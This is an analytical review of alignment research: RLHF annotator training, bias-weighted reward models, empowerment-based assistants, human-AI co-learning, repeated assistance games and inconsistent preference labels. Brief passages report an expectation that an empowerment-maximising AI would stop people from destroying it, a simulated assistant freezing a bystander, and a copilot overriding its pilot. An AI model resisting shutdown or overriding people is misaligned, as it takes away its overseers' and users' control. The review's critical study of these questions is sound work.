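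The samples are small, too. The significance tests compared individual choices, but in the training experiment each group's roughly 500 choices came from only ten people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply. The researchers also discarded data from subjects who seemed inattentive or didn't understand the game, 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and a developer who wanted such people would have to screen for them.

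The test with a new game matters most in practice, because a developer can't train annotators on a reward function that nobody knows yet. Subjects had the same lessons in the delivery game, then judged clips of a spaceship flying to Earth, with different objects and rewards. Those who had learned partial return applied it in the new game, but those who had learned regret chose no differently from the control group.

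Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. On seven-point scales, the regret group reported finding it harder to focus than the partial return group did (2.4 against 1.2) and being less skilled at working out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale, so fatigue can't be the full explanation. Regret also left less room for improvement, because it already predicted 73% of the control group's choices. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people come close to it without calculating.

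Closer conformity is useful only if it leads to a better reward function. To check this, the researchers fitted reward functions to the collected choices, worked out the best policy for each, and counted how often that policy scored close to the maximum. The interventions usually helped. One exception was training people towards partial return in the original game, where the fitted reward functions did poorly even though people followed the model well.

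This is probably because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Comparing two three-move clips therefore can't show whether each move loses or earns a point. The difference matters because a vehicle that earns points by moving has no reason to reach the goal. The data must include clips in which the vehicle reaches the goal early, and random driving had produced too few. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind, so a developer who trains annotators well can still fail by showing them the wrong clips.

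In the spaceship game, reward functions fitted to the regret group's choices did better than those fitted to the control group's, even though the regret group's choices conformed no better. The researchers judged this difference by eye from the curves, without a significance test, so it may be noise. If it is real, something other than conformity improved the reward functions.

### Fitting the algorithm to the person

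Training takes time, and subjects who were not taught a preference model finished in about half the time of those who were. Horter and colleagues instead change how much weight the algorithm gives each of the annotators' choices, without training them.

Many people make some errors of judgement in the same direction. In the Linda problem, a well-known example from psychology, people read about an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. If annotators choose this way, a standard reward model learns to reward the mistake. Using a single lower β (the assumed reliability of choices) for everyone doesn't help, because it reduces the influence of correct choices as much as that of mistaken ones.

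Horter and colleagues therefore give each comparison its own β. A language model acting as judge reads the question, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. A formula then converts D into β:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - D)}}$$

Here t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, t was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. With these values, the formula works almost like a switch. The reward model learns almost nothing from a choice whose β is close to 0.

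D refers to the answer the annotator chose, and this detail is essential. An annotator with statistical training may get the Linda problem right, and her choice is especially informative because the question is designed to mislead. When the researchers set β by how likely the question was to provoke a bias, ignoring the choice, the final model answered 9.4% of test questions correctly, about the same as with no correction. When they set β by the choice alone, it answered 54.6% correctly.

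The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases, CogBias (about 30,000 items) and BRU (205 items). They used no live annotators and generated the labels themselves, usually with three votes for the biased answer to every vote for the correct one.

On CogBias, a language model trained with the varying β chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and under 2% after training with β fixed at 1. Other fixed values and randomly drawn values did equally badly. The method reached 53.5% when biased votes outnumbered correct ones five to one, and 82.7% when the two were equal in number, compared with 47.9% for fixed β in the equal case. The model's score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, far above the 9–10% for fixed β, but its lead over the untrained model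 was not significant with only 21 test questions.

These gains are large, but most of them may come from the judge. Every question had one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that could spot the biased one had in effect found the correct one. The simulated annotators were wrong three times out of four. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four types where the judge was close to guessing, it improved by at most 1 point. The researchers also needed 20 labelled examples per type of bias, which they used to reverse the judge's verdicts where these were consistently wrong. The experiment shows that a good detector of errors can compensate for very bad labels, but not how the method would do on matters of tone or taste, where annotators have knowledge that the judge lacks.

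### Does better measurement change what people want?

An obvious objection to training annotators is that it may teach them what to want. A developer who trains people to prefer certain outputs and then reports that the AI satisfies their preferences has proved very little. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their reward function into a choice, not the reward function itself.

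The distinction is reasonable. They cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they approved of, so a choice can change without a change in taste. It is harder to tell whether their own experiments show that the underlying reward did not change.

Their evidence addresses a narrower worry, that the lessons simply taught people the game's scoring better. They argue that one group's choices would then fit both preference models best, and no group's did. The choices of people trained on partial return fitted the regret model less well than those of untrained people, so the training had probably changed the rule they used. The evidence for such a change is weaker for regret training. People who had learned regret made choices that fitted both models better than the control group's did, as one would expect if they had also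 come to understand the game better. They also failed the comprehension and attention checks less often: 1 of 11 people was excluded, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other groups.

These experiments don't show that training leaves people's own wishes intact, because the researchers told subjects what a coin and a sheep were worth. They needed a known reward function to calculate regret and measure how closely subjects' judgements conformed to it. But their instructions also fixed the values that training might otherwise alter. A direct test would let people decide for themselves how much a coin or a detour matters, and record those values by an independent method before and after training.

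The subjects' answers suggest that the worry is real. After the first training experiment, the researchers asked how often people had agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Agreement averaged 6.3 for the regret rule but only 4.2 for the partial return rule. The partial return group had labelled consistently using a rule that many of them only half accepted. This does no harm in the game, because the rule they followed is known and the algorithm can use it to work backwards from the labels to the rewards. In real annotation, where the reward function is unknown, a developer who saw the labels shift after training couldn't tell whether annotators had changed their minds or were just applying a different rule.

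People may form some opinions only when asked for them, in which case there is no underlying reward to measure and leave unchanged. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated how harmful two pairs of prompts were. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, though the difference was significant for only one pair. Such a shift could occur because people had a firm opinion but were asked a poor question, or because they had no firm opinion. Better wording would help only in the first case.

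Correcting for bias afterwards raises a similar problem. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which a bias can obscure, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule someone's explicit choice risks paternalism. They respond that they do this only where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That is persuasive for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but less so for a bias such as favouring immediate rewards, which can be hard to distinguish from a true preference for having something soon.

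With either approach, someone decides which rule annotators should follow or which of their choices to discount, and those decisions shape the model. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They conclude that companies disclose too little about RLHF for people with differing values to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

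## The view that the AI should protect the person's control without inferring a goal

Assistance games infer what a person wants from her actions, and RLHF infers it from annotators' choices. A third group of researchers proposes that when goals are hard to infer, an AI can still help by expanding what the person is able to do and letting her choose. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, imagine someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the destination it infers, or it could clear a path, which would help her even if the robot could not infer where she was going.

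An AI can widen a person's control without opening every option. In another of their examples, a robot operates four doors, but one is too small for her and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives her no more control than opening the right two.

### Measuring control

Researchers call this kind of control *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about later states:

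$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

Here s is the current state, A is the person's next few actions and S′ is the state they lead to. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information, I, is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it measures how much the person could influence, whatever she actually does. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

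Suppose a person stands in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, with one heavy block to her right and another below her. She can reach only the square she is on, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An assistant can slide the block on her right one square, either into the top right corner or into the centre. With the block in the corner, she can reach five squares within three steps, and her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With the block in the centre, she can reach only four, which gives 2 bits. The assistant should therefore choose the corner, and it can do so without inferring where she is going.

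Empowerment depends on how much her actions affect the outcome, as well as on how many outcomes are possible. If the floor were so slippery that she slid to a random square whatever she did, she might end up in any of the five, but her empowerment would be zero.

### From random moves to the person's own

Du and colleagues' assistant estimates a person's empowerment by simulating random moves she could make. It needs only the set of moves available to her, not the list of possible goals or the model of the person that goal inference requires.

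They compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid where four blocks surround the person. With the empowerment assistant, she reached her goal every time, in 4.8 steps on average. Goal inference also worked every time, and took only 2.6 steps, when it had two candidate goals and one of them was right. When the right goal was missing, or when every square was a candidate, it succeeded only about half the time. Inferring the goal is therefore the better method when the possible goals are few and known.

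In their user study of shared control, twenty people played Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game, with a copilot program that could override their commands. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely their end points varied. The researchers added this spread, with a small weight, to the copilot's reward. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra term.

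The copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the lander, which somewhat reduced the pilot's sideways control. Both copilots also earned reward for landing at the right site, although neither could see where it was. The study therefore shows that empowerment can improve a goal-based reward, but it does not show that empowerment can replace one.

Random moves are a crude approximation of a person's behavior, and simulating them requires a model of the environment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids both problems by measuring *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the action the person actually takes and later states, given how the person and the assistant currently behave. The system learns to predict later states with and without the person's latest action as input. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability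 to the second. If the action makes a later state twice as likely, the reward is 1 bit.

The predictions rely on *successor features*, learned summaries of the states that tend to follow the present one. A network learns them by training to match each moment to the future that followed it and to tell it apart from the futures of other moments. The method works from images and needs no model of the person's goals, but it must observe her actions.

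In the cooking game Overcooked, the new assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for the 2020 method. In a ring-shaped kitchen the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. The partner in these tests was a program trained by imitation, so they don't show how the method works with real people.

The paper's main theorem reintroduces some assumptions about the person. It states that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on her average reward when the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that she chooses according to the formula with the rationality parameter β, that every state is reachable, and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. Real people care about a few kinds of outcome and are indifferent to most, so a good average over all possible reward functions may mean little for them.

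An action that an observer could have predicted with certainty carries no information, so it adds nothing to a person's effective empowerment. If the cook always salts the water at a certain point, doing so doesn't add to her effective empowerment, even if the meal depends on it. The next method uses this to identify actions that an assistant can take over.

### Finishing what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of a program. Its method, Empower, needs only a collection of finished texts, not ratings or a record of which suggestions people accepted.

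1. Take a program and cut it at a random point. The assistant will see only what comes before the cut.
2. Ask a language model how probable the real continuation is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiply the probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Beyond that point, what the programmer wrote was too hard to predict.
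4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

The threshold is 2^(−η), where the developer chooses η. In simulated tests η was 0.32, so the total probability had to be above 80%. If every token were 90% likely, the assistant would learn to write two tokens and stop. In the study with people η was 4, which lowers the threshold to about 6%, so the assistant would learn to write 26 tokens.

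The predictability of text is only a rough guide to empowerment. A programmer's next token can't carry more information about the rest of the program than there is uncertainty about the token itself. Predictable text therefore gives her little influence, and she loses little if the assistant writes it. But text that is hard to predict doesn't always give her more influence. A variable's name may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does, but the assistant will still stop and leave it to her.

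The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* says the method needs only examples of human-written text. The experiments instead used a language model's attempts at 4,138 programming problems. The same model, Gemma-3-27B-it, played the programmer in the main simulated tests, where Empower did best. The study with real programmers is therefore the more important evidence.

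Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a small Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| Measure | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
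| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 is one-sided, so it counts only results in Empower's favour, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. The p-value for acceptance, 0.0002, is roughly what you get by treating all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent, even though they were made to only 18 people. Participants also found Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, which was not statistically significant.

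People evidently liked the assistant that made fewer suggestions, but it is unclear whether they liked it because it stopped in the right places. By simple arithmetic, each person accepted about 17 suggestions and rejected 190 from Empower, compared with about 21 and 310 from the baseline. They might have been just as pleased with a program that made short suggestions less often, without regard to empowerment. In the simulations, Ellis and colleagues also compared Empower with models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. Including one of these models in the user study would have helped to answer this question.

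### Options nobody wants

An assistant that maximises empowerment might work against choices that people should be free to make, because pursuing almost any goal means giving up others. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of having a child, which limits where a family can travel on holiday. Du and colleagues saw a simple version of the problem when they gave empowerment too much weight and the copilot overrode the pilot to keep the lander hovering.

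Empowerment also treats all influence alike. Suppose one control panel lets the cook choose any of eight dishes, while another only lets her set a lamp to any of 1,024 colours. The first gives her 3 bits of empowerment and the second gives her 10. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant can choose such useless control over an interface that lets the person reach every goal she might have, and that the gap between the two scores can be arbitrarily large.

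A person can have too many options, even when each one is useful. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces empowerment with a measure based on how likely the person is to reach each possible goal if she tries. In its simplest form, the measure is the logarithm of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. A cook with β = 2 picks the dish she wants 60% of the time from a menu of six, but only 28% of the time from a menu of 20. Her power on this measure falls from 1.1 bits to 0.6, while her empowerment, which ignores mistakes, rises from 2.6 bits to 4.3. An assistant using the new measure would stop adding dishes to the menu at about six. It would also sometimes ask her to confirm an order. In one of the paper's examples, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, the assistant asks for confirmation once.

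This answers much of the objection. The assistant doesn't have to guess which goal the person has, but it again needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one, both of which Du and colleagues had removed. Heitzig and Potham report no experiments, and they expect some side effects, including that the AI would usually stop people from destroying it because they would permanently lose its help.

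### When the obvious continuation is wrong

Empower assumes that the programmer would accept whatever is predictable, but what programmers usually write may not be what this one needs. Most loops in Python start counting at 0. If this programmer's loop should start at 1, the most likely continuation introduces a bug that looks right because it is common. The model that estimated what was predictable was given only the code so far, without the problem the code was meant to solve, and the researchers didn't remove failed attempts from the training data.

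The user study gives only indirect evidence of how often this happens. People turned down about 92% of Empower's suggestions, but typing past a suggestion counted as turning it down. They deleted less accepted text than with the baseline, though Empower's suggestions were also about half as long. Neither figure measures how many bugs they let through. Ellis and colleagues tested only competition problems, and they note that ordinary code may need a better way to judge what is predictable.

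### Whose control?

All three methods empower one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander to small simulated grids where an assistant moves boxes for a user. It compares the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant and with one that acts at random, and counts the layouts in which the trained assistant leaves the bystander less empowered. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

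| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Empowering the user often harmed the bystander, but inferring the user's goal did so more often, and the difference was significant in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowering assistant already assumed random movement when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

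The comparison with a random assistant affects what counts as harm. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was. That counts as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

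A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a total loss for another. Heitzig and Potham propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power. If its weighting parameter is set to 1 and two people have one bit of power each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing theirs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes ways to compute such a total from a model of the world. Someone must still choose how strongly to protect the weakest and whom to include.

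### What is left to the person

An assistant that only removes obstacles leaves the rest of the work to the person, who needs a goal and the skill to reach it. A cook with clean counters and a full pantry has plenty of empowerment, but still can't make curry without knowing how. Even with the better copilot, the people in the lander study failed two times out of three.

She also has to know what her actions will do. If someone swapped the labels on the eight-dish panel, each button would still produce a different dish, so her empowerment would still be 3 bits, but she would get the wrong dinner until she learned the new layout. Effective empowerment misses this problem too, because even random button presses influence what happens. Heitzig and Potham's measure captures it, since it depends on whether she would reach her goals. They expect an AI pursuing their objective to teach people useful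 skills, which would make sense, because a person who learns to cook can reach more goals in the same kitchen.

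## The view that person and AI should both change

Supporters of a fourth view argue that alignment is never finished, and that the person and the AI must both keep adjusting for as long as they work together. For example, a person who cooks with an assistant for a year will want different help by the end. She may have learned to toast her own cumin, or stopped liking curry. The assistant will probably have changed too, because developers keep replacing the models behind such products.

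In the other views, the person changes only in limited ways. The cook in an assistance game learns to act informatively, and annotators can learn to follow a preference model, but their underlying wishes stay the same. But people who use language models often change what they want. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) borrows the term *criteria drift* from earlier work by Shankar and colleagues, who found that users' standards change as they interact with a model's outputs. Someone might ask for short summaries, read ten of them, and discover that she minds missing figures more than extra length. An AI still following her first request would then be working towards the wrong goal.

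### Co-learning and bidirectional alignment

Huang, Cheng and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI* (2019). They start from the observation that people and AI make different mistakes, and that AI makes some mistakes no person would expect. Much research at the time tried to make AI systems explainable, but a person who understands an error still can't correct it without knowing what data or annotations would help. The person and the AI also keep changing, so a mismatch they have resolved may return in another form.

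Huang and colleagues therefore want each party to learn what to expect of the other, including its weaknesses. The two can then correct each other's errors and revise their own ways of learning. The AI has to learn to explain what it does and why. The person has to learn to express her intentions in a form the AI can use, find ways of teaching it, and adapt her vocabulary.

This is a framework with planned studies but no results. The team planned an "AI playground" in which designers would clean and label images, choose an algorithm, teach it to detect and follow objects, and then use it on a design problem. The team expected this work to build trust, partly because earlier research had found that people without technical training who build models trust the predictions more than experts do. That finding could equally be a warning, because the novices may not have learned how models fail.

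In 2024, Shen and colleagues turned the idea into a general framework with two directions of alignment. The first is the familiar task of fitting AI to human values. They call the second "aligning humans with AI", by which they mean helping people and societies adapt how they think and behave to the technology. The phrase suggests more submission to AI than the research involves. As examples of this research, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* lists explanations that stop people from relying on AI too much, tools that help users predict what a model will do, and studies of experts who negotiate over an AI's recommendations.

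In *Position*, the conference version of their review, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) report gaps in research on long-term interaction, mutual understanding and the modelling of human values. A review can identify such gaps, but it can't show that people and AI would do better if researchers filled them.

### Doing AI research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's FAIR laboratory, apply the idea to AI research. They want developers to build AI that does research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments and analysing errors. Developers would write benchmarks for these collaboration skills and train AI on them, as they do for coding. Human researchers should become more capable too, which is why Weston and Foerster call the proposal co-improvement. They oppose the goal of self-improving AI, which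 would do its own research and remove people from the process as soon as possible, and they claim co-improvement would be both faster and safer.

They give several reasons why this would be "faster". People and AI are currently good at different things. AI skills tend to improve when developers target them, as coding did. Past breakthroughs, such as the ImageNet dataset with the AlexNet network, or instruction data with RLHF, also took researchers much effort and many dead ends. Helping people do research should therefore bring the next breakthrough sooner.

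The coding precedent is a fair argument that collaboration can be trained. The history of breakthroughs is less useful, because it supports anything that speeds up research, including full automation. The case for collaboration over full automation therefore depends on the claim that AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. Weston and Foerster assert this without much argument, and the claim becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable. If AI outpaces people in more and more respects, as they expect, collaboration's speed advantage may be temporary.

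Co-improvement could be safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to steer. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal such as "solving AI", which takes no account of what people need. This argument has merit, but it depends on people being able to judge the work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks, warns that people in the loop may miss an AI's biases or even reinforce them. Weston and Foerster also assert, without reporting experiments, that co-improvement would be more transparent and make people more capable.

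They also expect their proposal, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, just as the rival programme would. They want people to remain necessary to all decisions after that, but they don't explain what would keep people necessary.

### The game, repeated

Unlike these proposals, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Mark Bedaywi and three Berkeley colleagues, defines success precisely enough to prove that two learners will reach it, though for a simple case. In the one-shot assistance game, a designer can compute the best pair of policies in advance. In this paper's version, the two players start without that pair and must learn over T rounds of play.

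The person has a goal, θ, which may change from round to round. In each round, she acts first, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

Unlike the robot in the 2016 game, this assistant sees the reward, but only for the response it gave. The person knows θ, so she can work out the reward for every other response too.

Suppose a cook wants one of three dishes each evening and can signal which by setting out one of two jars. The assistant then starts a dish, and they earn 1 point if it is the one she wants. Over 100 evenings, she wants curry 50 times, soup 30 times and dal 20 times. Two jars can signal only two dishes, so the best fixed pair of policies uses one jar for curry and the other for soup, and earns 80 points. *Assistance regret* is how many fewer points the cook and assistant earn than the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would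 have earned. If they earned 60 points while learning, their regret is 20.

The theorems use a lower benchmark, a fraction α of that best total:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t, \pi_A^t; \theta_t)$$

Here π_H is the person's policy, π_A is the assistant's, and the superscript t marks the policies they used in round t. The main result sets α to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the example, this lowers the benchmark from 80 points to about 51, so the pair with 60 points beats it.

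Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give two reasonably fast algorithms, one for the person and one for the assistant. Over T rounds, their regret against this benchmark grows no faster than T to the power 3/4, apart from logarithmic factors. Playing 16 times as long multiplies the bound on total regret by 8, so the bound on average regret per round halves. In the long run, the person and assistant together earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

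### Too many codes, and no agreed one

The first obstacle is the number of possible policies. With ten dishes, five jars and ten responses, the cook has 5¹⁰ policies and the assistant has 10⁵, so there are nearly a trillion possible pairs.

A planner doesn't have to search them all. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the planner can work out the cook's best action for each dish, as in the 2018 update by Malik and colleagues, so it only has to choose one response for each jar. These choices have diminishing returns, because if one jar already produces a good curry, a second that does so adds little. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and computer scientists have fast methods for maximising them approximately.

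The 63% comes from the last step of such a method. The planner first allows mixtures, for example "start curry" with probability 50% for each of two jars. It counts this as a full curry, since the two halves add up to one. Then it draws one response for each jar to get a definite policy. If the draws are independent, curry turns up at least once with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. With ten jars at 10% each, the probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. As curry is spread evenly over more jars, the probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

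The second obstacle is that nobody gives the two players a common plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left open how independent players might settle on the same code. In the 2026 solution, the person works out each round which pair of policies a planner would choose, given all her past goals, and plays her half. The assistant never sees its half. It keeps a separate record for each jar, tries different responses, favours those that have scored well, and allows that the best response may have changed.

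The total regret is then at most the sum of the planner's regret, the assistant's loss while catching up, and a small allowance for bad luck. The planner's regret grows roughly as √T, and its plan changes roughly √T times. An assistant that must follow p changes loses about √(Tp). Substituting √T for p gives √(T × √T), which is T to the power 3/4.

The players can do better if they agree on a code before they start. Whenever the plan changes, the person plays a prearranged random string of actions as an alarm, then uses further actions to spell out the assistant's new policy. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 8 rounds and the policy takes another 10. The chance that the alarm ever occurs by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. Since the assistant no longer has to rediscover each new policy by trial and error, regret grows only as √T, again apart from logarithmic factors.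 No pair of algorithms can improve on that rate in general. It is not known whether players can reach it without agreeing on a code first.

### Why 63% is the limit

No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this share of the best joint reward, unless every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Suppose each of the assistant's possible responses is a base sauce that suits several dishes. The cook has five signals, so the two need to choose five sauces that together suit as many dishes as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that approximating it better than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

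If two learners could efficiently beat 63%, someone could turn any coverage problem into such a kitchen, let the learners play, and get a better answer than Feige's theorem allows. Fast randomized algorithms could then solve every problem in NP. Computer scientists write this as RP = NP, and few believe it is true.

The limit applies even when signalling carries no penalty and the players have identical goals. But it concerns the hardest games. Many kitchens may be much easier, and players with unlimited computing time could do better in all of them.

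### A stable person and an adaptive assistant

The proof works because the person changes her strategy rarely and the assistant tracks her changes quickly. She changes plan about √T times in T rounds, which is about 100 times over 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 times over a million, so she holds each plan for longer as the game goes on. If she revised her signals every evening, the assistant would keep learning codes she had already dropped. This adds to the idea of co-learning, in which both parties should keep growing but there is no guidance on how fast each should change.

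The assistant's part is realistic because it needs only its possible responses and the rewards it has received, and any algorithm with the best possible tracking rate works. The person's part is far more demanding than anything people do. She must take every past goal into account, solve an optimisation problem with a variable for each combination of her actions and the assistant's, and convert the solution into a policy using the same random numbers every time. The theorem shows that a suitable pair of learners exists, but it doesn't show that a person and an assistant would behave like that pair.

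The guarantee also becomes useful only after a very large number of rounds. The bound for players without a shared code includes a factor that grows with the number of actions and is about 100 when each player has ten. Even without the logarithmic factor, and with the unstated constant taken as 1, the players must pass 100 million rounds before the total available reward exceeds the permitted regret. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bound may grow faster with the number of actions than it needs to.

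### Adapting or drifting

The cook's goal may change every evening in these theorems, but the whole sequence of goals must be fixed before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can affect what she wants. The theorems depend on this assumption. In a game with ten dishes and nine signals, a hostile opponent who chooses each evening's dish after studying how the pair has played can limit them to half the available points on average, although some fixed pair of policies would have earned at least 90%. Even the lower benchmark, 63% of that 90%, is about 57%, so the pair would miss it however long they played.

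Real changes of taste are seldom that hostile, but they can be harder to notice. Suppose the assistant makes poor soup and the cook gradually stops wanting any. She now usually wants curry, which the assistant makes well, so the pair's score goes up and the evening is a success as measured by assistance regret.

The main objection to having both parties change is that a person who adapts to an AI may drift away from what she wanted, and every measure of her satisfaction may improve as she does. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research showing that after people choose an option they often come to value it more, especially if they were unsure to begin with. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* describes "epistemic drift", in which people gradually adopt the machine's criteria and become less able to criticise its recommendations. The review *Understanding the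 Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern that long dealings with autonomous systems could wear down people's moral skills. Vallor concludes that nobody understands this risk well enough yet.

The objection applies most directly to Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. They argue that human values must adapt as AI evolves, and that people and superintelligent AI should shape shared values together, because values imposed from one side would not accommodate a superintelligence's autonomy. As a safeguard, they leave the ultimate decision with humans, but this is weak on its own because people would make that decision using values the AI had already helped to shape.

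One reply is to limit how much change is allowed. *Co-Alignment* (2025), which tested mutual adaptation on simulated stand-ins for people, uses a budget based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a cook who made curry half the time starts making it either 80% or 20% of the time, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. Such a budget can slow drift, but it doesn't distinguish a change she would welcome from one she would resent. *Co-Alignment* acknowledges that deciding how much influence an AI should have requires more than a technical bound.

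Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems already influence what people want, so treating preferences as fixed only leaves that influence ungoverned. Not all such influence is bad. For example, schools try to teach tolerance, and health services try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and broader values. An assistant that talks the cook out of a takeaway may be overriding a momentary want in favour of her commitment to cook more. Designers should therefore judge how a person's preferences develop over time, and check that the changes are coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that the person endorses them on reflection.

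This is a persuasive case against treating preferences as fixed. The endorsement test is harder to apply, because the person endorsing the change has already changed. A cook who has come to love curry will probably say she is glad she did, whether the assistant taught her to taste the spices or just kept spoiling the soup.

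## Can people give signals good enough to train on?

When people give judgements to train an AI, any label may reflect a settled opinion or just the first answer that came to mind. Developers have mostly assumed that each label carries some information about what the person wants, and that errors will cancel out across thousands of labels. In 2026, several researchers tested these assumptions on the kinds of judgement that developers collect.

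### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question at different times, their answers were often only weakly correlated. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, looks for them in RLHF data.

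Most preference datasets can't reveal non-attitudes, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, contain enough repetition to do so, and both use scores from 0 to 100. PRISM contains 683 pairs of nearly identical items in which the same person scored both, and in 20% of these pairs the scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered help.

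The equivalent figure for PluriHarms is 36%, but it includes pairs of prompts that differ in how harmful they are. When the two prompts meant the same thing, their scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of pairs and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persisted among people who passed attention checks.

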